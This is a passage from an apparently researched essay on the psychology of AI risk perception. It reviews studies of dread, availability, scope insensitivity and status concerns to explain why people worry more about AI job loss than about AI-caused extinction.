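Some of these guesses are disputable. An AI-designed virus could kill within weeks, while a gradual loss of control might take decades to kill anyone, so people could reasonably answer the question about delay either way. Someone who finds the idea of AI catastrophe absurd won't dread it at all. People also have only partial control over losing status to AI, since a translator can retrain as a teacher but can't stop her clients from buying the software.

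Overall, though, AI catastrophe looks like a more extreme version of nuclear power, and job loss looks closer to cars. Extinction should therefore alarm people much more than unemployment, and it seems to when pollsters ask about human survival on its own. But dread can't explain why people put job loss first when both harms are on one list.

The comparison is a little unfair to job loss, because three of the nine scales are about death. A man of 55 who loses the only trade he knows may suffer terribly, but his loss would still get the lowest possible score for fatality. Fischhoff and colleagues designed the scales for things like handguns and surgery, and included none for lost income, shame or lost standing. So people may mind job loss a lot even if it gets a low dread score.

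The second dimension may also help to solve the puzzle. In the 2013 data, hazards that people dreaded more seemed riskier, but hazards that seemed more unknown seemed *less* risky, and the two effects were almost equally strong:

perceived risk = 35.3 − 4.48 × unknown + 4.36 × dread

A score of zero on either dimension is that of an average hazard. Suppose, using invented scores, that AI catastrophe scored 3 on both dimensions. Its perceived risk would be 35.3 − 13.4 + 13.1, or about 35, no higher than that of an average hazard such as commercial aviation. If people dreaded job loss an average amount but understood it better than most hazards, with a score of −1 on unknown, its perceived risk would be about 40, higher than that of AI catastrophe.

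Applying the formula to AI goes well beyond the evidence. The formula comes from 30 everyday hazards, and participants thought science understood the risks of nearly all of them. Studies of AI can still test the formula's prediction that people may dread AI, find it mysterious and rate its risk as modest.

### What people answer about AI

For *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues asked 300 Italian workers in April 2025, about half of them in information technology, to rate seven digital hazards on scales from 1 to 7. The workers rated generative AI the most unknown of the seven by a wide margin, at 4.5. They dreaded it about as much as phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into clicking a link) and password theft, giving it a dread score of 4.4. But they rated its overall risk at only 3.9, compared with 6.1 for phishing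 and 6.3 for stolen passwords.

However, the study does not support the idea that mystery itself lowers perceived risk. Workers who found generative AI more unknown rated it just as risky as their colleagues did. Those who dreaded it more rated it riskier, and this link was stronger for AI than for any other hazard. The questionnaire described generative AI as tools like ChatGPT that produce text and images, so participants were probably thinking of fake photographs or bad advice. Their answers are weak evidence of how they would rate extinction.

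A larger German study, *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), did ask about extinction. Its 1,100 participants read short statements about what AI might do within ten years and rated how likely each one was, how risky it was for them personally and how positive or negative they found it. The researchers converted the answers to scales from −100 to +100.

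| "In 10 years, AI…" | Expected | Personal risk | Positive or negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 | 57 | −46 |
| destroys many jobs | 46 | 49 | −34 |
| destroys humanity | −20 | 42 | −43 |
| threatens my professional future | −18 | 15 | −28 |

People thought the destruction of humanity was a worse prospect than the destruction of many jobs, as the theory of dread predicts, but they did not rate it as riskier. A possible rival explanation, which doesn't involve status, is that they expected AI to destroy many jobs but not humanity. Someone who takes "risk" to mean both how bad a thing is and how likely it is could sensibly put jobs first.

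The order matches the American polls, in which job losses in general ranked above extinction, and extinction ranked above losing one's own job. But the first two are only seven points apart, which could easily be chance. Each participant rated only 15 of the 71 statements, so each statement had about 230 ratings, and these varied widely. The low score for "my professional future" is clearer, although more than a fifth of the participants were retired and had no professional future to lose.

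Loss of control scored higher than job loss or extinction. Perhaps people can imagine a machine that won't obey, but not how that could lead to extinction. When asked what the main focus of AI governance should be, 45% chose human control and supervision, and 13% chose transparency, the next most popular answer. Protecting jobs was not among the options, so this doesn't show that people would put control above jobs.

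### A danger nobody remembers

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, a habit that psychologists call availability. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1981), in *Perceived risk*, describe experiments in which students and League members estimated how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. They overestimated dramatic causes such as tornadoes and murder, and underestimated less dramatic ones such as diabetes. Availability would lead people to rank job loss above extinction, because almost everyone knows somebody who has lost a job but has no example of human extinction to recall.

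But availability predicts a low rank for catastrophe only if people find catastrophe hard to picture, and films have given them plenty of images of it, like the one from *The Terminator* that came to the Minnesota truck driver's mind. The end of the world is also spectacular, which is the quality that makes tornadoes seem common.

How easily people can imagine a risk may affect how likely they think it is. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues asked students to imagine having a disease that the researchers had invented. Students who imagined familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who tried to imagine vague ones, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to. If the same is true of AI, asking people to picture a takeover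 could reassure them when they can't work out how it would happen.

A danger can also become vivid before it has hurt anyone. In the 1970s, biologists publicly raised possible dangers of recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genes from different organisms. According to an account that Slovic and colleagues quote, the scarier the scenario, the more publicity it got, and many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. The AI warnings of September 2026 could have had a similar effect.

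Two studies offer some evidence about AI itself. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* asked 89 people how likely advanced AI was to cause extinction or severe disempowerment if development continued unimpeded. They answered before and after hearing a talk and a two-sided conversation at Harvard. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%. Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and a fifth lowered it. The event may have given newcomers a picture of the danger that they had lacked, or they may simply have heard some good arguments for the first time. The audience had chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the study had no comparison group.

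In the other study, reported by the University of Zurich, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed more than 10,000 people different accounts of AI. According to Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*, the accounts of future catastrophe raised concern, but people still worried more about present harms such as job loss, bias and disinformation. So making catastrophe easier to think of didn't make it people's main worry. Perhaps reading about it once has less effect than years of hearing friends talk about layoffs.

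### A danger that feels far away

Extinction may also feel distant. The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed construal-level theory, which holds that people think more abstractly about things that are distant in time or space, unlikely, or likely to happen to somebody else. People may worry less about dangers they think of abstractly.

The clearest experiment on whether people worry more about risks that seem closer is about health. Chandran and Menon (2004), in *When a Day Means More than a Year*, told some participants how many people fall ill "every day" and others how many do "every year". Those who read "every day" felt more at risk themselves, because the danger seemed closer and more concrete. There seems to be no equivalent experiment on AI catastrophe, although it would be easy to run a survey that asks some people about extinction "by 2030" and others about extinction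 "this century".

The evidence on AI is only indirect, and it points the other way. Across the 71 statements in the German study, the perceived likelihood of an event had no clear relationship with its perceived risk. Brauner and colleagues go too far when they conclude that felt distance makes no difference to how people evaluate AI. Every statement had the same ten-year deadline, so the study couldn't show any effect of distance in time. People who expected more of the events to happen also saw somewhat more risk on average.

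Polls about work provide a better objection to the idea that people worry most about the nearest harms. Far fewer people worry about losing their own job than about jobs in the country over the next 20 years. Yet for most working people, losing their own job would be the nearest of these harms, since it could happen next month.

Optimism about oneself may be one reason. Carbone and colleagues asked participants how much at risk they were from digital threats, compared with people of the same age and computer skills. On average, both the IT workers and the others thought they were less at risk, and the IT workers were more confident of this. That can't be true of most people in a representative group. A programmer who thinks that AI will replace other programmers but not her would be making the same mistake about work. If people do make this mistake, they may worry least about losing status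 themselves.

### Fear with nothing to do about it

People may also rank catastrophe low because they feel helpless. On the dread map, a lack of control makes a hazard more frightening. But Kim Witte, a communication researcher, argued that feeling unable to control a danger can also make people stop thinking about it.

In Witte's model, people who hear a warning first consider how serious the threat is and whether it could affect them. If it seems trivial, they ignore it. If it frightens them, they consider whether anything would work against it and whether they could do it themselves. If they believe both, they try to control the danger, for instance by getting vaccinated. Otherwise, they try to control their fear, perhaps by avoiding the subject, deciding that the warning is exaggerated or getting angry with whoever gave it.

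In an older experiment, reported in *Effects of Fear and Specificity of Recommendation upon Attitudes and Behavior*, Leventhal, Singer and Jones (1965) gave Yale students pamphlets about tetanus. More frightening pamphlets did not get more students vaccinated. But when the researchers added a campus map showing the clinic and asked students to plan a time to go, the share who got the injection rose from about 3% to 28%. *A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) combined many such studies and found that strong warnings changed behaviour most when they came with an effective action to take, and produced the most defensive reactions when they didn't.

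Nearly all of this research is about health, where the remedy is often an injection or a condom. Nothing an individual can do about rogue AI is nearly as effective. In a 2019 British survey by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, as described by Brauner and colleagues, participants felt that they had little influence over AI and that companies and governments controlled its development. The truck driver said much the same. But nobody seems to have tested whether feeling powerless about AI leads people to turn away from the threat.

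If most people had avoided thinking about the risk, so many Americans probably would not have told Quinnipiac that they are concerned about human survival. Helplessness fits better with surveys in which people choose from a list, since someone can skip an unpleasant item without denying that it worries them. Helplessness might also explain why jobs and human control tied in the AP-NORC poll. That poll asked what the government should do, and people who can do nothing about AI themselves may still think that a government can.

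An experiment could test this by warning all participants about AI catastrophe and telling only half of them about a measure that might prevent it, such as an international limit on training the most powerful systems. If people rank catastrophe low because they feel helpless, those who heard about the measure should rank it higher than those who didn't. If they ranked it no higher, it would be more likely that people put jobs first because they think catastrophe is improbable or care more about jobs.

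### What the averages hide

Most maps of dread place hazards by their average ratings, so they can show an order that few people hold. Suppose two neighbours both rate their worry about job loss at five out of seven. One rates extinction at seven, and the other rates it at one because he thinks it is science fiction. The average for extinction is four, so job loss ranks first on average, although one neighbour worries more about extinction. Fox-Glassman and Weber acknowledge this problem in their study, and add that averages probably make individuals look more consistent than they are.

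Averaging people's ratings can also exaggerate the influence of dread. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 risks, including AI. When they averaged the ratings for each risk, perceived risk had a correlation of 0.82 with a dimension much like dread, where 1 would be a perfect match. Carbone and colleagues compared individual people and found correlations from 0.26 to 0.47, depending on the hazard. The two studies covered different hazards and measured dread somewhat differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that dread predicts which hazards a society fears much better than it predicts which people fear them.

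Some researchers now sort people into groups instead of averaging them. Carbone and colleagues found four groups of workers. A quarter of the workers had the highest levels of both dread and uncertainty about digital hazards, and nearly a third had the lowest dread. Another 30% were moderately worried and uncertain but did the least to protect themselves online. Witte's model would predict roughly this, but these workers also rated their own expertise lowest and may not have known what to do. The boundaries between the groups are fairly arbitrary because the groups overlapped heavily, with a separation score of only about 0.1, where 1 is best.

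*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) applies a similar method to a nationally representative Pew survey and also finds distinct types of people. It notes that people who fear one kind of technology tend to fear others, so some who worry about both rogue AI and job loss may simply be anxious.

Critics also object that researchers choose the scales and may leave out something that matters to people. When Hussain and colleagues added data on the words that people associate with each risk, they could explain 91% of the variation in perceived risk, up from 82%, so the nine standard scales had evidently missed something. Two dimensions may also be too few, since in these data the second was barely more important than the third, fourth or fifth.

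Loss of standing could be one of the things the scales miss, but nobody has added it to them. A study that included it would have to compare individuals, because an overall average can't show whether the people who put job loss first are the ones who think they have the most standing to lose.

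## Scope insensitivity and how people judge human extinction

An AI disaster that killed a million people might feel much the same as one that killed all eight billion. Scope insensitivity is the tendency to value preventing a harm about equally, no matter how many people it affects. If people react to extinction as they would to a far smaller disaster, they could rank it too low compared with other problems, including lost jobs.

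### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

The best-known evidence comes from economists Exxon hired to test whether contingent valuation surveys work. These surveys ask people how much they would pay to protect something. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska, and Exxon expected a claim for harm to wildlife that most Americans would never see. Nobody buys or sells that wildlife, so the authorities were likely to use such a survey to put a price on it.

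In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) surveyed 1,205 shoppers at two malls in Georgia. The shoppers read about migrating waterfowl that die when they land in ponds of waste oil, and said how much they would pay for nets to cover the ponds. A third of them read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another third 20,000, and the rest 200,000.

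| Birds saved each year | Mean payment | Median payment | Mean payment per bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | $25 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | $25 | 0.04 cents |

Asking about saving a hundred times as many birds raised the mean answer by $8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The answers varied a lot, but the groups were large enough to detect even a doubling of the mean. In a second experiment, among shoppers who named their own price, those asked about limiting the damage from small oil spills offered slightly more than those asked about all spills, including small ones.

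Three similar groups offered much the same amount, and the study's weaknesses don't explain why. Exxon had an obvious interest in this result, although Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the bird survey to pass such a simple test. The economists discarded 29% of the answers about birds, including protests and implausibly large bids, and the shoppers they surveyed weren't typical Americans.

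A better objection is that each shopper saw only one number. Few people know whether 20,000 dead waterfowl is a lot, and with no other figure for comparison, they may have paid what they usually give to a good cause. Kevin Boyle, one of the economists, makes a similar point in his foreword to the 2010 edition. In a shop, people can see the alternatives before they choose, and people have been more sensitive to scope in surveys that show them several levels of damage.

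Economists who defend contingent valuation add that many surveys do find people offering to pay more for larger benefits, and that careful design can solve many of the method's problems. After the bird study, a panel of experts advising the US government wanted such surveys to pass a "scope test", in which separate groups must offer more when the benefit is larger. Boyle wrote in 2010 that this was still difficult to show. People can evidently respond to scope, but they often don't when they see a single number on its own.

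### Lives in a small camp and a large one

People may be less willing to save the same number of lives when those lives are part of a larger group. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996) describes an experiment run while the refugee crisis that followed the Rwandan genocide was still recent. Students decided whether to send a plane that could purify enough water to keep about 1,500 sick refugees alive each day. They sent it to a camp of 11,000 people 93% of the time, but to a camp of 250,000 only 59% of the time, although it would save the same number in either. These figures exclude students who thought the plane would save more people in the smaller camp.

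The plane would have met 45% of the small camp's need for clean water but only 2% of the large camp's. Students seem to have judged the proportion rather than the number, so 1,500 lives seemed like very few in the large camp. The researchers call this psychophysical numbing and compare it to a candle, which lights up a dark room but makes no visible difference in a bright one. Slovic also uses the broader term psychic numbing, which the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton introduced to describe people who stopped feeling anything after the bombing of Hiroshima.

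In another of their experiments, 54 students imagined that they were officials in a small developing country, choosing between programmes that cost about the same. One would reduce unemployment at home, another would repair the roads, and two would each save 4,500 refugees abroad, one in a small camp and the other in a large one. On a scale from −6 to +6, where positive numbers meant preferring to save the refugees, the small camp scored 0.45 and the large camp −0.20. On average, then, students valued saving 4,500 lives about as much as better roads or lower unemployment.

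This is weak evidence that people put jobs before lives, because the refugees were foreigners, an official's first duty is arguably to her own citizens, and the averages combine the jobs programme with the roads. It does show that when two very different goods are close in value, numbing can determine which one people put first.

The effect shrank when the researchers made the treatments easier to compare. They asked 165 students how many lives a medical treatment would have to save to deserve $10 million. About two thirds required more lives saved for deadlier diseases. Their median answer was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year, and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. But when the same students saw three treatments side by side, with the number of lives each would save, at least half ranked them by that number. Only about 16% ranked them by the proportion of victims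 saved.

An article from the British Academy suggests why people struggle to tell large death tolls apart. People judge a death toll by comparing it with others they know of, and most deadly events kill only a few people. A crash that kills 20 is therefore worse than most events they can remember, while disasters that kill two million and three million are both above the range of tolls they use for comparison. If this is right, extinction should be especially hard to judge, since no event in memory has killed even one billion people.

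### How much worse eight billion deaths feel

A simple formula can describe this kind of numbing:

v(N) = N^a

Here N is the number of deaths, v is how bad they feel (with one death counting as 1), and a sets how quickly that feeling grows as deaths increase. If a is 1, twice as many deaths feel twice as bad. If a is below 1, each further death adds less than the one before. The curve has the same general shape as the value function in prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. In *Valuing life* (2024), the psychologist Paul Slovic recalls that when he first saw that function, he ran to tell Tversky it was terrible, because it meant that a life loses value when others are also in danger.

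If a is 0.1, one million deaths feel about 4 times as bad as one death, and eight billion feel about 9.8 times as bad. Eight billion deaths therefore feel only about 2.5 times as bad as one million, though they are 8,000 times as many.

The value of 0.1 is only an illustration, and the evidence gives very different values. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people judged the size of various wars, and their judgments gave a value of 0.32 for a. At that value, a war with nine times as many deaths seems about twice as large. The researchers say three times, but that would need a value of 0.5. When people saw the same casualties as deaths per day instead of deaths per war, a rose to 0.99, and the numbing practically vanished. The bird payments imply a value of about 0.02.

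| Value of a | Where it comes from | How many times worse 8 billion deaths would feel than 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every death counts equally | 8,000 |
| 0.99 | War casualties, as deaths per day | About 7,300 |
| 0.32 | War casualties, as deaths per war | About 18 |
| 0.1 | The example above | About 2.5 |
| 0.02 | Payments to save birds | About 1.2 |

Nobody seems to have measured the parameter *a* for human extinction, and applying a value from past wars to the end of humanity is a large extrapolation. A change of wording can take people from strong numbing to almost none, so *a* probably depends as much on the question as on the person answering it.

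### When more victims bring less help

Under the formula, more deaths always feel at least slightly worse. Slovic and his colleagues think even this is too optimistic, because people sometimes care less in total as the number of victims grows, an effect they call compassion fade.

Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014), in *Compassion Fade*, showed 208 Swedish students a photograph and description of a hungry seven-year-old girl, a hungry nine-year-old boy, or both. Students said they would give an average of 37.7 Swedish crowns to one child and 26.3 crowns to the two together. They also felt better about giving to one child, and this difference statistically accounted for the difference in donations. When another 168 students could give away money they had just earned, they gave an average of 24.5 crowns to one child and 21.5 to two. This smaller gap is significant only by a lenient, one-sided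 test.

Slovic sees the same pattern in the Rwandan genocide, in which about 800,000 people died in 100 days while the rest of the world did little to stop it. Numbness may have played a part, but governments had other reasons to stay out, such as the risk to their own soldiers, and these could explain their inaction even if compassion never faded.

The experimental evidence is mixed too. The meta-analysis *Helping one or helping many?* combined 95 samples totaling 13,259 people and suggests that people help less when there are more victims. However, *The elusive power of the individual victim* found no difference between charity appeals about one victim and appeals about many. *Compassion for all* examined real donations on a crowdfunding site and found that projects raised more money when they seemed to help more people.

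A replication has also cast doubt on a closely related finding. Slovic's account relies partly on work by Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov, who found that people gave more to a single sick child with a name and a face than to a group of eight. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated one of their experiments with 2,003 Americans in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*. According to FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect*, an entry in a database of replications, people were no more willing to contribute to an identified victim than to an unidentified one. This result does not show that the number of victims affects people's willingness to give.

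Psychophysical numbing therefore has better support than compassion fade. This matters for AI because numbing only makes extinction feel less bad than it should, while compassion fade could make extinction feel less bad than a much smaller harm.

### Parfit's three outcomes

The deaths discussed so far are those of people alive today. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that counting only these deaths leaves out most of what makes extinction bad. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because extinction would also destroy humanity's future (Schubert 2018). Survivors of the first war could rebuild, and humanity might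 last for millions of years.

With eight billion people alive, the smaller war would kill 7.92 billion and the larger war 80 million more. Anyone who counts only the living should therefore disagree with Parfit, even if they are sensitive to numbers. The answer changes if future people count. The philosopher Nick Bostrom conservatively estimates at least 10^16 future lives, more than a million for every person now alive.

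The formula v(N) = N^a can't represent Parfit's view, because its curve is flattest at the point of extinction. Slovic describes a different curve for how people ought to value lives. It bends upward when the next deaths would wipe out a whole group or species.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They first asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said it would. They then asked other participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. The researchers used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible, and dropped the words "peace" and "nuclear war". Participants who ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst then said which difference was greater, and the researchers counted those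 who chose the difference between 80% and 100% as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

Participants saw one of five versions. The control version contained only the three outcomes. In the second, the victims were zebras. In the third, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. In the fourth, participants were asked to remember the long-term consequences and told that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe but would have no future after the larger one. In the fifth, humanity would have a very long future without war, crime or depression unless it went extinct.

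| Version | British public (1,251) | American public (855) | Oxford students (196) | People devoted to reducing existential risk (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

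Parfit's prediction was right, since fewer than a quarter of the British and American participants found extinction uniquely bad without prompting. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the victims' immediate suffering and neglect the long term. The zebra version supports the claim about suffering, assuming people feel less for zebras. The sterilisation version also supports that claim in the British sample, but in the American sample the difference from the control group could have been due to chance.

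The evidence that people neglect the long term is good but not perfect. A single reminder doubled the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad. But the reminder also told them that survivors might recover, which the control version never mentioned. Someone who had assumed that civilisation would never recover from losing 80% of humanity would then have reason to change her answer. Participants may also have guessed what the researchers wanted, because the instructions put "the long-term consequences" in bold.

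The percentages exclude people who ranked the outcomes in an unexpected order, including 17% of the British control group. Perhaps some of them thought it would be worse to survive among billions of dead than for everyone to die at once. Including them lowers the British figures to 19% for the control version and 39% for the version with the reminder, so the reminder still doubles the share.

Even after the reminder, half of the British participants who gave the expected ranking did not find extinction uniquely bad. Some may care more about people who exist than about people who might exist. That is a moral position, and Parfit's disagreement doesn't make it a bias. But people do seem to care somewhat about humanity's survival. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues report that people preferred a small population that lasts a long time,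 such as one million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a larger one that ends sooner.

### Extinction beside other public problems

People can think human extinction would be bad without wanting governments to make preventing it their top priority. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) report five studies in which they asked Americans and Chinese people about both. Their questions covered extinction from any cause, with AI as one of several examples.

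When 185 Americans considered extinction risk on its own, 63% agreed that reducing it should be the "very highest priority" of governments and society. But when another 251 Americans ranked eight goals, preventing extinction came sixth. Health care came first, followed by poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Only better transport and fewer car crashes ranked lower. Jobs were not on the list, so the study can't show whether people would put them first, though poverty's high rank suggests they might.

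The average rank of extinction was 5.3 out of 8, but people disagreed about it more than about any other goal, so some must have ranked it near the top and others near the bottom. In the surveys, 21% to 27% of participants said that extinction within a century would be neither good nor bad, and 7% to 9% thought it would be good. Insensitivity to numbers is hardly the main reason these people would rank it low.

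Hopelessness doesn't seem to be the reason either. Of the first group of Americans, 92% thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly. In the later survey, people rated governments' ability to reduce it meaningfully at 5.8 out of 7, and ordinary citizens' at 3.0. This fits the idea that people feel personally helpless about extinction but still expect governments to act.

The median American participant put the chance of human extinction this century at 5%, close to the 6% that a survey of 80 specialists had found, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%. But the median American said the chance would have to be 30% for extinction to deserve the highest priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40%.

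Such a high threshold looks like scope insensitivity, so the researchers tried to correct it. They asked half of a group of 1,000 Americans how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became the highest priority. Then they asked all 1,000 the same question about the whole world. Thinking about the city first lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. But those people did not prioritize preventing extinction over health care, education and three other issues any more than the rest did.

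In another experiment, a short lesson in multiplying the size of a harm by its probability didn't change the threshold or the priority, but it lowered the median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%. Coleman and colleagues suggest that priorities may be relatively fixed, and acknowledge that they didn't carefully measure how much people prefer to help those already alive.

Priorities did differ between surveys, however. On a scale from −3 to +3, where positive numbers favour preventing extinction over the five other issues, the average without any intervention was 0.54 in the city experiment and −0.68 in the lesson experiment two months later. Participants in the city experiment had all just read about a risk that would certainly kill everyone if it happened, which may have made extinction seem more urgent. If so, a few sentences of description changed priorities more than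 either intervention did.

### What numbness can explain about jobs

People may be just as insensitive to the number of lost jobs. Suppose AI put 20 million people out of work, and one death felt ten times as bad as one lost job. If every person counted equally, the deaths of eight billion people would be 4,000 times as bad as the job losses. With a at 0.1 for both harms, extinction would feel only about 18 times as bad. Extinction will always feel worse as long as one death feels worse than one lost job and people are equally insensitive to the scale of both harms.

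Something else must therefore reverse the order, and the obvious candidate is perceived likelihood. Imagine a person who thinks mass job loss is 50 times as likely as extinction and who weighs each harm by its probability. She would put jobs first if she were this numb to scale, but extinction first if she weren't. So scope insensitivity could help explain why Americans in Anthropic's survey cited job loss so much more often than rogue AI, but only together with beliefs about likelihood.

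People might also be less numb to lost jobs than to deaths. They regularly hear unemployment figures, which they can compare with a forecast of job losses, but they have nothing similar for extinction. But a friend's redundancy may upset them more than a forecast that 20 million people will lose their jobs. No study seems to have tested whether people worry more when told that AI might destroy more jobs. Pew asked only whether there would be fewer jobs, so the 71% who said yes could have been thinking of a few thousand or of 50 million.

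Slovic suggests that a smaller problem can also come first when people feel nothing about a large tragedy. He argues that more immediate and tangible concerns then capture their attention, and they stop weighing the two against each other. In his main example, leaders who had sworn to prevent genocide let security concerns take over. A voter could likewise agree that extinction would be terrible and then think only about her mortgage. But Slovic developed the idea to explain why governments ignore atrocities, and it would explain a focus on rents or hospital queues just as well as a focus on jobs.

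Scope insensitivity matters little to someone who is afraid only for herself. She is comparing one job with one life, not judging large numbers, so she should fear death more than losing her job unless she thinks death is much less likely. Even when people think about everyone, more deaths make a catastrophe worse, but more people out of work can make unemployment less humiliating. An accountant who cared only about status should therefore fear an AI that replaces only accountants more than one that replaces everybody.

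## Status threat and the politics of automation

Economists have used surveys and laboratory games to test whether people care about rank apart from pay, and political scientists have looked for the same concern in elections. Few of these studies are about AI, and in many of them rank and money change together. The useful ones resemble Case A, in which a worker keeps the salary but the occupation loses prestige, or Case B, in which everyone's income falls equally.

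### Half the income and a higher rank

A good is positional if its value to its owner depends on how much of it others have. A large office is partly positional, because it stops being impressive once everyone has one, while a day off is hardly positional.

Solnick and Hemenway (*Is more always better?*, 1998) asked 257 staff and students at Harvard's school of public health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In the first, they would earn $50,000 a year and other people $25,000. In the second, they would earn $100,000 and other people $200,000. About half chose the first world, giving up half their purchasing power to earn more than other people. Position mattered most for attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and least for holidays. AI could easily make a supervisor's praise less valuable without changing anyone's pay.

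In another survey, described on the blog Overcoming Bias, only 33% chose the $50,000 world. But when all the sums were larger, so that the choice was between earning $200,000 and $400,000, 48% preferred the smaller income and the higher rank. Perhaps people care more about rank once they have enough to live on. If so, a guaranteed income would not remove the fear of losing status to AI, and might even make it more prominent.

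These choices are hypothetical, so respondents lose no real money by giving up $50,000. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that the answers depend on how the survey is built and how much respondents know, and that people's actual choices show they care about real income, not relative income. People may also want rank for practical reasons. Someone who earns half as much as everybody else could expect to be outbid for every house near a good school, even if she reads in a survey that prices are the same.

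Kuziemko, Buell and colleagues (2013), in *Last-Place Aversion*, describe a person's wellbeing with a formula that keeps the two motives apart. In its simplest form it is

u = (1 − α) f(y) + α g(r)

where y is income, r is rank counted from the bottom, and α is the weight the person puts on rank, between 0 and 1. Only r changes in Case A and only y in Case B.

How much a fall hurts also depends on the shape of g. If people care only about not being last, g is 0 for the person at the bottom and 1 for everyone else. A profession that dropped from second most respected to twentieth would then lose nothing, because it would still be far from the bottom.

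### Games in which somebody comes last

Kuziemko and colleagues tested this version of g in two laboratory games. In the first, 84 people played in groups of six. A computer gave each player a different sum between $1.75 and $3.00, showed everyone the ranking, and offered each player either a certain 13 cents or a gamble with a 75% chance of winning 50 cents and a 25% chance of losing a dollar. The two options were worth about the same on average. But the last player was 25 cents behind the next, so they could move up only by winning the gamble.

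Players in last place gambled about 13 percentage points more often than those in the top four places. Among everyone else, rank made little difference. When the economists allowed for each step down the ranking having the same effect, the gap fell to 10 points and could have been due to chance.

The second game is very similar to Case A. Six players held $1, $2 and so on up to $6. Each of the four in the middle had to give an extra $2 to the person just above or just below them. They could not keep the money, so the choice did not affect their own earnings. But neighbours were only a dollar apart, so a player who gave to the person below would fall behind them.

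Overall, players favoured the poorer of the two people about three times in four, but less than 60% of the time when they were in second-to-last place and doing so would put them at the bottom. When the economists repeated the game with eight players, the reluctance shifted from fifth place to sixth and seventh, so people were apparently avoiding the bottom of the ranking rather than a particular position.

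Some people will protect their rank even when losing it costs them no money, but most players accepted the loss, even when it put them last. The ranks were random and the players anonymous, so nobody could gain or lose respect. Kuziemko and colleagues chose this design to keep concern about status low, and they expect it to be stronger in real life. But they admit that a game may put people in a competitive mood.

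The researchers also surveyed 489 American workers in late 2010, when the federal minimum wage was $7.25 an hour. Almost 80% wanted to raise it. Support was lowest among people earning between $7.26 and $8.25, who might have got a raise but would have lost their lead over the worst paid. Their support was about 14 points lower than other workers' after adjusting for things like education and party, and fear of losing their jobs did not explain the gap. Without adjustments, the gap was nine points, which could be due to chance.

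Other researchers have had trouble repeating the laboratory results. A replication database lists one attempt to repeat the work of Kuziemko and colleagues, by Camerer and colleagues (2016), and records it as a failure. Martinangeli and Windsteiger (2020), in *Last word not yet spoken*, also found no last-place aversion when they copied the original design. They did find it when players kept the same rank from round to round, along with a dislike of being overtaken across most ranks.

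This general dislike may matter more for AI than strict last-place aversion, which would make people near the bottom the most afraid of losing status. In Anthropic's survey, people with postgraduate degrees worried more about job loss than those who had not gone beyond high school. People at the top may particularly dislike losing their place. In three studies of imaginary competitions with over 3,000 participants, *Preferences for rank in competition* found that falling from first place to second hurt more than falling from second-to-last to last. A surgeon might feel the same about her profession losing its rank, though these studies tested imagined ranks, not a position earned through 15 years of training.

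### Paying to keep one's place

AI is more likely to threaten people's status than to raise it, and people seem to react more strongly to losses than to gains. *Holding your place* (Yong, Pettit and Spataro, 2010) reports three experiments on status within groups. In the first, people were willing to pay more to avoid losing status than to gain it. In the second, they worked harder to keep it than to gain it. The four studies in *Cheating to get ahead or to avoid falling behind?* (Pettit, Doyle and colleagues, 2016) found that people were also more willing to cheat to keep status than to gain it.

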